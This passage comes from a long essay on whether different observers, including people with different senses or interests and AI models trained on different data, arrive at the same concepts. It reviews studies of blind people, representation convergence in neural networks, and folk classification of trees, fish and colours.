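People who have been blind since birth provide more direct evidence of how a missing sense affects everyday concepts than gases and thermometers do. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 such people and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Participants received cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, and sorted them into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers compared how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile.

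| | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Correlation between sighted group's piles and evolutionary relatedness | How concisely and consistently sighted people described the piles (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about animals' colour, even though colour is what sighted people find easiest to put into words. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly from descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that they mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. But an animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

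The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said they have skin. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differs most in shape, 65 percent of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63 percent of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes worked better than sight. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, as most fish do, while most sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

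We would expect roughly this pattern from the earlier example of the two cameras, because an animal's shape is closely related to facts that a blind person can learn in other ways, while its colour is not.

Blind people know a lot about colour. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many can tell that red is closer to orange than to green. The National Eye Institute (2021), reporting on research at Johns Hopkins University, said they also understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. But they may not use this knowledge. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

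Blind people can also make good guesses about the colours of things that nobody has described to them. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind adults and 59 sighted ones how many colours objects such as a fairy-tale book or an instruction manual were likely to have. On average, a blind participant's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a large sighted group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted participant's. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are usually for children, and that colours catch a child's attention.

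These studies are good evidence that people can acquire a concept without the sense that normally goes with it, but much weaker evidence that they would develop the concept independently. The blind participants had human brains, spoke the same language as sighted people and had lived among them all their lives. People in a community where nobody had ever been able to see could not have learned from others that colour exists.

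### Which instruments an observer would build

A community of blind people might still discover light. Its scientists would feel the sun's warmth on their skin and notice that it disappears in the shade. In 1800, William Herschel discovered infrared radiation when a thermometer warmed up beyond the red end of a spectrum, where he could see nothing. Blind scientists with a prism and a thermometer could map the visible spectrum in the same way.

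Soto came to accept a general version of this reply. Observers can use what they detect to form correct hypotheses about what they don't, as long as the same physical laws connect the two. They can then build an instrument, such as a thermal camera, and in time they will use its readings almost as naturally as another sense.

Wentworth's example is the DNA of a species of tree. The trees resemble one another and can interbreed, so something inside them must carry the information they share. Biologists could infer this long before they could read the information. Even after they isolated DNA, Wentworth says, it took most of a century to obtain the sequence. Discovering that a latent variable exists is therefore often much easier than learning its value. The sequence is a good natural latent, since biologists can estimate it from almost any moderate-sized sample of the trees.

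These discoveries were possible because the hidden thing had effects that people could already detect. Shalizi and Moore describe how such effects lead to new instruments. An intelligent observer whose measurements don't predict their own future values will suspect a missing variable and look for a way to measure it. Jaynes similarly advises anyone who seems to see a violation of the second law to look for an unobserved variable before announcing a sensational discovery.

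The two kinds of argon show where this method fails. Before Whifnium is discovered, people can predict the argon's future pressure, volume and temperature well from the current values, so they have no reason to look for another variable. They would have to find Whifnium by luck or while studying something else. Until then, not knowing about it doesn't make their predictions worse. But if someone else starts using Whifnium, people who don't know about it will see the argon do work they can't explain, which will give them a reason to investigate.

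Stakenborg objects that data from instruments still depend on the observer's senses and theories, because people design instruments around both. Cameras record light that human eyes can see, and microphones record sounds that people can hear. Scientists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because existing theory predicted the Higgs boson and indicated which energies to search. A civilisation with other senses or theories might build different instruments and collect very different data.

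This is convincing about cameras, which people build to look at the pictures, but less convincing about the collider. Human senses give no hint of the Higgs boson, which physicists reached through a long series of theories and experiments. The collider does show that the order of discovery depends on what an observer already believes. Two civilisations could therefore have different instruments and different concepts for a very long time. They would be slowest to agree about things that, like the two kinds of argon, have almost no effect on anything one of them already measures.

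## Training data: whether AI models converge on the world or on the human record of it

AI models mostly learn from photographs and text that people have collected, so human senses and interests shape the data. This makes it hard to know what to conclude when two models have similar concepts. But researchers can inspect the inside of a model far more easily than the brain of a squirrel or an owl, and since 2024 they have made many comparisons between models.

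### Comparing the insides of two models

A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. To compare two models, researchers check whether inputs that have similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. They don't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and numbers in the same position have no particular connection.

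The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how much two models agree on which items are similar. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers can use 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The vision model converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the language model does the same for each caption. For a picture of a lighthouse, the researchers find the ten other pictures with the most similar lists, then the ten other captions whose lists are most similar to that of the lighthouse's caption. If three of the ten captions belong to three of the ten pictures, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all 1,024 items. It is 1 for two models that agree completely and about 0.01 for two unrelated models.

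In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues used this measure to support the claim that neural networks with different training data and goals are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Language models that predicted text better tended to match vision models more closely, as did better vision models when compared with language models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike.

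Huh and colleagues expect models to converge because there are fewer ways to do many tasks than to do a few. Larger models are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions rather than complicated ones.

They also offer a proof for an idealised world, which consists of a series of separate events. Photographs and text each record every event in their own way, and neither loses any information. One common kind of training teaches a model to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. A model that does this perfectly gives observations a and b a similarity of

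log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

plus a constant. The formula measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. It depends only on the events, so a model that sees photographs and a model that reads text must arrive at the same similarities.

Findings on colour roughly match the proof's prediction. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, then compared the result with how language models trained only on text arrange them. Both arrangements were close to how people perceive colours, so text evidently contains much of what blind people learn about colour from conversation.

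The weak point in Huh and colleagues' argument is the assumption that neither pictures nor text lose any information, a problem they raise themselves. Words may not be able to convey what a total solar eclipse looks like, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. To test this, they had a language model shorten long, detailed descriptions of pictures by different amounts. The longer versions matched the pictures better.

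This is much the same restriction as in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which guarantees a translation only for observables that both observers can predict. Even without this restriction, the agreement was modest. The highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16. That is sixteen times the chance level, but it means that the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

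### Later tests

Some of the original evidence came from measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities instead of the nearest neighbours. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such measures favour large models, for two reasons. First, even two sets of random numbers get a positive CKA score, and the score rises with the count of numbers per input, relative to the number of inputs. Large models use more numbers per input. Second, large models have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models provide 144 chances of a good match, while two 40-layer models provide 1,600.

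Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They repeated the whole calculation many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and counted only the agreement that exceeded what shuffling produced. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

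The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly reports that agreement between two models falls as the test demands a closer match between their similarity values, and that the advantage of larger models fades too.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models agree even about neighbours, except in a loose sense. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 percent. The neighbours of a car photograph might include a bus and a motorcycle only because the collection contains nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs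 of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more, so the size of the collection can't fully explain the drop.

In a large collection, the vision model can find another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car seen from any angle. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. If the comparison uses the closest 1 percent of the collection rather than a fixed number of neighbours, the score stays about the same as the collection grows. The two kinds of model therefore agree about broad categories, but much less about which items within a category are most alike.

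Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On CKA, which mainly reflects the broadest differences, the models' agreement was then 83 to 92 percent of the level between two vision models. On a measure that ranks every pair of photographs by similarity, it was only 51 to 58 percent. Koepke and colleagues infer that missing information only partly explains the gap, and that each kind of model arranges fine detail consistently but differently from the other. Another of their results doesn't fit this inference well. The gap was smaller when they ranked only photographs from the same category, with agreement at 77 to 85 percent of the level between two vision models.

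They also found that the link with ability had weakened. The newest and strongest language models, as measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning, matched vision models less well than the 2024 trend predicted. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. They compared 21 language models' scores on a general-knowledge exam with how well each matched a vision model:

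| Captions | Correlation between exam score and agreement with vision |
|---|---|
| Short captions written by a machine | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Careful human descriptions | 0.66 |
| The same descriptions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

Agreement apparently depends on how well a caption describes the picture rather than on its length. A language model's agreement with vision models was not significantly related to its skill at mathematics, which has less to do with what things look like. With good captions, the best pairs of a language model and a vision model scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. On the Wikipedia data, most of the agreement remained when Herbst and colleagues cut each language model's list of numbers from several thousand to about 100, so the part that the two kinds of model share is small. Since they used collections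 of 1,024 items, their results support convergence on broad categories but don't resolve the objection about fine detail.

A different correction makes the agreement look much stronger. A caption describes only part of a scene, and Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats this as measurement error. The paper uses 20 people's captions for each of 5,000 video clips to estimate how well models would agree with unlimited captions. For 11 of the 16 language models, CKA scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.27 with a single caption and from 0.44 to 0.56 after correction. For a separate set of photographs, the average agreement between three large language models and the vision model came within 0.06 of the agreement between the vision model and its closest counterpart from another family.

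These results conflict partly because the studies use different measures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that recent studies apply different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models. CKA gives most weight to broad differences, so Kutlu's high scores are compatible with the low scores that Koepke and colleagues found.

Kutlu also points out that averaging captions corrects for the quirks of individual writers but not for the habits they all share. If everyone mentions the dog and nobody mentions the gravel, averaging more captions won't add any information about the gravel. The corrected score therefore measures how well a vision model matches the average human description of a scene, which may differ from how well it matches the scene itself.

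### The human-record explanation

Stakenborg thinks the human record is enough to explain why models agree, because people decided what was worth photographing or writing about. Cars, for instance, fill both photographs and text because people drive, photograph and discuss them. Stakenborg describes the usual training sets as different snapshots of the human internet. If networks also share a preference for simple solutions, we should expect them to end up with similar concepts.

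The proof by Huh and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because its "events" can be whatever the data happen to record. If a dog and a juggler are each in view 10 percent of the time in a park, independently of each other, then seeing the dog is no evidence about the juggler, so the formula gives the two a similarity of zero.

Now suppose that people take a photograph only if there is a dog or a juggler to look at, which is 19 percent of the time. Each then appears in 53 percent of the photographs, and both appear in 5 percent. If they were independent in the photographs, both would appear in 28 percent, so the similarity is now

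log₂ (0.053 / (0.526 × 0.526)) ≈ −2.4 bits

A vision model trained on the photographs and a language model trained on flawless captions of them would both learn that dogs and jugglers tend not to appear together. Their results would match perfectly, but the pattern would come from how photographers choose what to photograph. Pictures taken at random times by a camera fixed to a post would not show it.

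A more capable model might work out how photographers behave and correct for it, just as someone looking through a holiday album doesn't conclude that the family lives on a beach. The example therefore doesn't show that models must be limited to the human record, only that we can't tell from two models' agreement whether they have got beyond it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the hypothesis on similar grounds. It accepts that models may converge on the structure that generates their observations, but not that they therefore converge on a single underlying reality.

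Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, put the objection in biological terms. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and act on and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet but not red. Bosch and colleagues argue that a network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its design, data and training goal. In their view, today's networks resemble one another and human brains because they all have a human Umwelt. People took the training pictures, mostly of places where people live, and often chose the categories too. Bosch and colleagues allow that some concepts could be universal, such as a solid obstacle, which sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all detect. But they would attribute such a concept to overlapping Umwelten, and would not expect every capable system to arrive at one best model of the world.

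In most experiments so far, the models all learned from human data, and the two explanations predict the same results. Their predictions differ for a model trained on data that people did not select with human interests in mind. If models converge on the world, this model should still agree with any other model about whatever both have data on. If models converge on the human record, it should agree best with models whose data came from a similar source, even when all of them are tested on the same things.

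They also disagree about why good models differ. If there is one best representation, differences between models are errors, which should be unsystematic and shrink as models improve. Bosch and colleagues expect lasting differences that follow from each system's circumstances. They point out that to recognise objects, most conventionally trained vision networks rely more on texture, while people rely more on overall shape. Defenders of convergence could reply that those networks were not good enough yet. But Bosch and colleagues cite evidence that better performance doesn't necessarily make a network more like a brain.

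Evidence about word frequency is harder to assign to one side. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. They attribute the agreement to models encoding the same relationships between objects and attributes, which scarce data blurs. This fits convergence on the world, since more examples of a rare thing should increase agreement about it. But how often a word appears depends on how much people care to write about the thing it names, so models agree most about the things that interest people most.

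Wentworth could reply that the human record is itself evidence about the world. People may photograph whole cars, and have a word for them, because the parts of a car stay together and move as a unit. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the independent support that AI models are supposed to provide for natural abstractions. Models that learn from people will inherit human concepts, and so agree with one another, whether those concepts are natural or peculiar to people. Their agreement is therefore mostly further evidence about people.

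Either explanation is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret the concepts of current models. Stakenborg's is less reassuring about future models, because it relies on developers continuing to train on human data. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that people may not be able to interpret even the concepts that many models share.

### Models of molecules and materials

Chemistry provides some of the best evidence about models that did not learn from photographs and ordinary text. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. The models varied in design, training data and form of input. Some take a molecule as a line of text listing its atoms and bonds, while others take each atom's position in space. The researchers gave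 different models the same structures and measured how similarly the models arranged them in their internal representations.

Models that take text as input and models that take atomic positions agreed with each other more than the vision and language models in the 2024 study did, by a similar measure. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones were closer to the best model. Huh and colleagues would predict this pattern, and photographers' habits have no influence in this field.

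Stakenborg suggests that a model trained only on quantum-mechanical simulations might form representations incommensurable with everyday categories. Many of the materials models come close to this, since they learned from energies and forces calculated by quantum-mechanical methods. Edamadaka and colleagues compared such models with general language models trained on the internet, which were given each molecule as text. The language models represented the molecules about as similarly to the simulation-trained models as specialised chemistry models did when reading the same text. This is evidence against complete incommensurability, but it covers only small molecules, which chemists have written about at length, and it doesn't test whether a simulation-trained model could represent an everyday object such as a chair.

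Other results suggest that data matter most. When the test materials resembled the training data, models with the same training set but different designs were more alike than models with the same design but different training sets. The weaker models also differed from one another in many ways, as expected if each made its own mistakes.

On large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data, the pattern reversed. Nearly all the models performed poorly, yet they arranged the molecules in very similar ways because they had all lost the same important information. Models with the same design now resembled one another most. Agreement on unfamiliar inputs can therefore come from a shared failure, so anyone using agreement as evidence of truth also needs a separate check on whether the models are right.

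### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also predict its data very well without finding the summary a scientist would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. It did this accurately even for solar systems it had not seen.

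Vafa and colleagues then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's account of gravity:

1. They trained the model a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit.
2. They asked it for the force at other points. A model that already represented the relevant masses and distances should have needed few examples to get these right.
3. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity implied by the model's answers.

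The predicted forces were poor, and the law bore no resemblance to Newton's. It also changed when Vafa and colleagues used different portions of the data. They concluded that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb rather than one compact theory.

The human record can't explain this result, because the training data were coordinates from a simulation. But the result is weaker evidence against natural abstractions than it first appears. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet kept to a fixed ellipse. Someone who knows the ellipse and the planet's timing can predict all its later positions without any idea of force, as Kepler did before Newton was born. Learning a law of gravity would therefore have done little to improve the model's predictions. The model was also trained only on orbits, and Huh and colleagues explicitly limit their hypothesis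 to systems that perform well on many tasks.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. A model that had learned to predict legal moves distinguished sequences of moves mainly by which moves were legal next, when it should have distinguished them by the position they led to. Two different positions can allow the same next moves, so a model can confuse them and still name a legal move, but a player who wants to win has to tell them apart. In both experiments the researchers controlled the environment and the data, and the model failed to learn something that its training task did not require.

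### The same surroundings through different sensors

The human-record explanation would be much easier to test if two models learned about the same surroundings through different sensors, with no person deciding what to record. None of these studies quite does this.

Pictures and captions come from the same scenes, but they aren't independent records, because a person writes the caption after looking at the picture. The same problem affects Koepke and colleagues' comparisons of text with video and with sound, where agreement about close neighbours again fell as the collection grew. For small molecules, the line of text and the atomic positions describe the same structure, and Edamadaka and colleagues note that they contain nearly the same information.

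Proteins come closest. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists use different laboratory methods to find the order of the amino acids and the shape. Edamadaka and colleagues found that models of the order and models of the shape agreed almost twice as well as the best comparable pairs for small molecules. But some of those models had learned from both kinds of data. The order also largely determines the shape, so the two kinds of model should agree well.

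Bosch and colleagues recommend training networks on a much wider range of data, including data from neglected senses such as smell and echolocation. For example, one could leave a thermal camera and a microphone in a forest for a year, recording at random times, and train a separate model on each one's recordings. A third model could be trained on photographs that visitors took there. If models converge on the world, all three should form similar groups of the things they can all detect, such as large animals, which are warm, noisy and visible. If they converge on the human record, the first two models should form similar groups and the third should form different ones.

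The experimenters would have to measure how much the three sets of data have in common before they could treat a low score as evidence that the models had found different abstractions. A silent, cold-blooded snake, for example, might appear in hundreds of the visitors' photographs but leave almost no trace in either recording.

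## Interests: how the questions asked change the best summary

Two observers with the same sensors, the same data and equally good memories could still need different summaries because they want to know different things. Harwood designed the second version of his pixel game to isolate this case.

### Two players, one board

The board is the same 6-by-6 grid as in Harwood's argument about memory, and player A again scores by making the top half black and the bottom half white. Player B gets a point for every black square in the middle 4-by-4 block and every white square on the rim. The players are otherwise the same, and both must keep their programs short. Harwood suspects that A would develop concepts of a top and bottom half, and B of a rim and middle, though he didn't train any systems to check.

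These two ways of dividing the board are statistically independent. The top half contains 10 of the 20 rim squares and 8 of the 16 middle squares, so learning that a square is in the top half doesn't change the chance that it is on the rim, and the mutual information is 0 bits. If A leaves the board exactly as it likes, B scores 18 out of 36, the same as B's average on a randomly coloured board.

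One commenter replied that the players would need each other's categories if they shared a board. They want different colours on 18 of the squares, so B would constantly undo A's work. To predict what B will do to a square, A has to know whether the square is on the rim. With only its own categories, A's best guess is that B always wants white, which is right for 56 percent of the squares.

This is a good answer to Harwood's complaint that people learn the honeybees' concepts only if they set out to understand bees. Player A cares only about its own score but still has a reason to learn what B is tracking. However, the answer works only for observers who affect one another, and A would be learning "rim" as a fact about B, which it could forget if B left.

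Wentworth agreed with a similar point that another commenter made to him in 2021. An otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential enough agents use it, because it then helps predict what happens. For example, 100 metres is an arbitrary distance, but anyone who wants to predict where sprinters will slow down has to know about it.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which came up earlier in connection with the renormalisation group, shows exactly where an observer's interests enter. The best summary is the one that minimises

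I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

Here X is the data, T is the summary, and Y is whatever the observer wants to predict. I(X; T) is the number of bits the summary keeps about the data, and I(T; Y) is the number of bits it provides about Y. The observer wants the first to be small and the second to be large. β is the number of bits of memory the observer would use, at most, to gain one bit of prediction. The observer's interests determine Y and, to some extent, β.

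In the pixel game, X can be the square under the cursor and Y the colour that the player wants there. Player A has three obvious options:

- Remembering nothing scores 0.
- Remembering which half the square is in scores 1 − β.
- Remembering the exact square scores 5.17 − β, because it takes 5.17 bits to pick out one of 36 squares.

Lower scores are better, so A should remember the half whenever β is above 1, and never needs the exact square. Player B has the same data, but the half provides no information about the colour B wants, so remembering it scores 1, which is worse than remembering nothing.

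Nothing in the formula favors neat shapes. There are more than four billion ways to divide the board into two groups of 18 squares. Each takes 1 bit to remember and would be the best summary for some scoring rule. So if good summaries form a discrete set, as Wentworth believes, the reason must be Y or some other limit on the observer. When he replaced queries that the observer chooses with everything far away, he was in effect proposing to fix Y for everybody.

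The pixel game also exaggerates the effect of interests, because its scoring rules are arbitrary. Suppose a wood has equal numbers of two species of tree, which people can tell apart by their leaves. One visitor wants strong timber and another wants edible nuts. In one species, 90 percent of the trees have strong wood, compared with 10 percent in the other, and the same percentages apply separately to edible nuts. If the visitors can see only the leaves, both should remember the species, which gives each of them 0.53 bits of information about the trait they want. Their best summary is the same despite their different interests, because the leaves are informative about timber and nuts only by revealing the species.

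The visitors' summaries would differ if one could test the wood and the other could look at the nuts, because each would then do better to record their own result. Interests therefore matter less when the same few features predict more of what observers want to know. Wentworth expects a great deal of overlap, because he takes natural abstractions to be the information that is relevant to many different things in many different places.

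Interests matter more when memory is limited. Remembering both which half a square is in and whether it is on the rim takes 1.99 bits and lets an observer play for either side, but an observer with room for only 1 bit has to choose which fact to keep. A commenter on one of Wentworth's posts argued that the best lossless compression of data doesn't depend on anyone's goals, while the best lossy compression does. The commenter therefore expected concepts to be less uniform where even a good summary is too big for the observer.

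Wentworth answered that a mind can still refer to such a summary, as it can to the tree's DNA. This explains how two people can talk about the same thing, but not which parts of it each should remember.

Researchers use a similar method in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. They simplify a problem by merging two states if, for every action, both bring the same immediate reward and the same chances of moving into each merged group. A robot that earns a point for sorting balls from boxes can treat a red ball and a green ball as the same state. If it earns points for sorting red things from green things, it should merge a red ball with a red box. But if green balls tend to burst in the bin and lose the robot a point later, it has to keep them separate from red ones even when sorting balls from boxes, although both earn the same reward at first.

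### Small changes of interest

In his post, Harwood credits "Alex" with a suggestion for reconciling such cases with the natural abstraction hypothesis. A small change in a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in its abstractions might require "exponentially different" goals. Strange abstractions would then be possible only for systems with contrived goals. Harwood asked whether anybody had worked on this and said he had found nothing similar.

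The pixel game allows a rough check. We start with player A's scoring rule and reverse the wanted colour on a few squares, with equal numbers in the top and bottom halves. The table shows how much information the old division of the board shares with the new one, and the score of a player who keeps using the old division.

| Squares reversed | Information shared (bits) | Score with the old division (out of 36) |
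|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 34 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 32 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 28 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 24 |
| 18 | 0.00 | 18 |

Reversing two squares removes nearly a third of the shared information but lowers the player's score by only two points. A player that must keep its program short may therefore ignore the change, because handling the exceptions would take extra rules. Its abstractions would stay exactly the same until there were enough exceptions to justify a new division. This supports the first half of the suggestion and gives Wentworth some of the discreteness he wants, because the limit on program length favours simple shapes.

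This example counts against the second half. Player B's rule differs from player A's on only 18 squares and is no more contrived, yet the two players' summaries share no information. We could define the difference between goals so that these two rules are very far apart, but then the second half would be true mostly by definition. A better test would be to train systems on a series of gradually changing rewards and compare their internal representations at each step.

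### People with different uses for the same species

Experts who work with the same trees for different reasons provide some evidence about real concepts. In 1997, Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran asked 24 Chicago-area tree experts to sort cards naming 48 local species into groups of trees that "go together by nature". They then had the experts combine these groups into larger ones, divide them into smaller ones, and explain their choices.

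*Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) reports that tree experts broadly agreed about which trees were similar. Most of the groups they sorted trees into followed botanical families or physical form, but some depended on the experts' jobs. Landscapers, who have to find suitable trees for particular places, made the most groups based on use, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. Parks maintenance workers mainly added one such group, "weed trees", which grow quickly, have weak wood and make a mess. Taxonomists made no groups based on use.

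It is less clear how closely the experts' groups matched scientific classification. Lynch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 for the taxonomists, but *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, by Medin, Ross and colleagues, gives a range of 0.37 to 0.85 across the types of tree expert in the same experiment. The figures may come from different calculations. Medin, Ross and colleagues also report that the landscapers' groups matched scientific classification less well than the other experts' groups did.

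Lynch and colleagues also asked the 24 experts and 20 students how good an example of a tree each species was. People often judge the most average member of a category to be its best example, but these experts preferred tall trees and gave low ratings to weeds. After adjustment for other factors, the experts' ratings correlated at 0.54 with height and −0.59 with weediness, but only 0.35 with similarity to other trees. The students mostly gave high ratings to trees they knew. Few of them had heard of the Amur maple, but they rated it highest, presumably because they knew other maples. The experts ranked it 46th out of 48.

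The differences between jobs were smaller. Height mattered to the landscapers and taxonomists but not clearly to the maintenance workers, and the ratings of any two groups of experts correlated at between 0.75 and 0.81. Interests don't fully explain even these results. Lynch and colleagues could not identify any goal that would make experts prefer tall trees, and the taxonomists gave weeds low ratings although they had made no separate group for them. The differences between groups are also uncertain because there were only five taxonomists, nine landscapers and ten maintenance workers.

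Jobs made a bigger difference when the experts had to use what they knew. In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (1996), Coley, Medin and colleagues told them about two new diseases, one affecting white pines and weeping willows and the other affecting two kinds of birch, and asked which would probably affect more other kinds of tree. Pines and willows have little in common, so a disease that attacks both might attack almost any tree. Across a series of such questions, taxonomists chose the disease of the more varied pair 86 percent of the time and landscapers 71 percent, but maintenance workers only 27 percent. In the birch example, almost all the maintenance workers chose the birch disease, often reasoning that it would have many chances to spread because birches catch diseases easily and people plant them everywhere.

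Both answers are sensible. One treats the trees as samples from a family tree, and the other treats them as a population in which something is spreading. But the maintenance workers generally had less formal education than the other experts, so their jobs may not be the only reason for the difference.

Coley and colleagues found more agreement between two groups whose lives had much less in common, American students and the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who farm and hunt in the rainforest. Both groups were fairly willing to generalise from one kind of trout to all trout, but much less willing to do so from trout to all fish. This suggests that categories such as "trout" and "oak" are useful to people with very different interests. But the students knew little about trout or oaks, and Coley and colleagues suspect that they relied on language instead. An English speaker can infer from the name "red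 oak" that it is a kind of oak, even without being able to recognise one.

The study of fish compared two groups with similar activities but different cultures. Medin and colleagues asked 16 Menominee and 16 European-American fishing experts in Wisconsin to sort 44 species. A single shared pattern accounted for 57 percent of the variation in how people sorted the fish, but they gave different reasons for their groups:

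| Reason for a group | European-American experts | Menominee experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biological family or appearance | 62% | 33% |
| Use or desirability | 32% | 27% |
| Habitat or other ecological facts | 6% | 40% |

Observers can therefore sort things into similar groups while thinking about them differently. Medin and colleagues give the extreme example of the wood tick, which picks out roughly the same animals as the human concept "mammal" by detecting butyric acid. This gives Wentworth's view some support, because a creature with very different senses and interests draws nearly the same boundary. But the tick presumably doesn't know that these animals also feed their young on milk.

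The two groups of fishing experts also differed when Medin and colleagues asked how pairs of species affect each other. For a set of 34 pairs, the Menominee experts mentioned an average of 28.3 relationships and the European-American experts 17.3. The researchers had asked these questions quickly, in a series of more than 400. When they asked about the 34 pairs again about a year later, at a slower pace, the averages were 32.6 and 29.3, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The European-American experts now mentioned more cases of fish eating other species' eggs, which they had tended to overlook when thinking about the adult fish that people want to catch.

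The researchers had not planned this comparison, and some of the participants had changed. Still, it is good evidence that the two groups knew much the same things but didn't bring the same things to mind. That would mean their interests and habits affected which abstractions they used but not which ones they could acquire. The result also counts against the idea that similar goals are enough to produce similar concepts, since both groups had spent decades trying to catch the same fish.

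### Names for colours

Languages differ in how many basic colour words they have and where they put the boundaries. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) explains this pattern with the same formula as before, where X is now the colour a speaker perceives and T is the word the speaker uses. More words allow more accurate descriptions but make the vocabulary more complex. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the languages they studied came close to the best possible compromise between accuracy and simplicity, and that changing a single number, β, reproduced most of the differences between the languages.

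This is a small amount of variation compared with the number of ways to divide up the colours. The theoretical vocabularies also changed through sudden transitions as β increased, which gives some support to Wentworth's claim that good abstractions are discrete. But all the languages are human ones, and the formula starts from human colour perception, so it predicts how people will divide up the colours they see but not how bees would.

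The formula also depends on how often speakers need to mention each colour. Suppose a language has two words for four neighbouring shades. If people mention all four equally often, the most informative boundary puts two shades on each side, and each word gives the listener 1 bit. If people mention the first shade half of the time and the others a sixth of the time each, the same boundary gives only 0.92 bits on average. Giving the first shade its own word raises the average to 1 bit again. The best boundary has moved because people talk about different shades, even though their eyesight is the same. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) argues that both perception and what people need to talk about influence colour words in real languages.

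Nobody designs a language to be efficient, so some other process must bring it close to the best compromise. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) simulates a possible process with neural networks. The networks learned colour words from one another over repeated rounds and used them to communicate. Their final vocabularies were efficient and similar to human ones. Neither learning alone nor communication alone produced this result as clearly.

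The need to learn words and communicate is not unique to people, so this is modest evidence that other observers that communicate would divide up the colours similarly if they saw the same ones. It is not evidence that an observer with nobody to talk to would divide them up at all.

### Which concepts are most exposed

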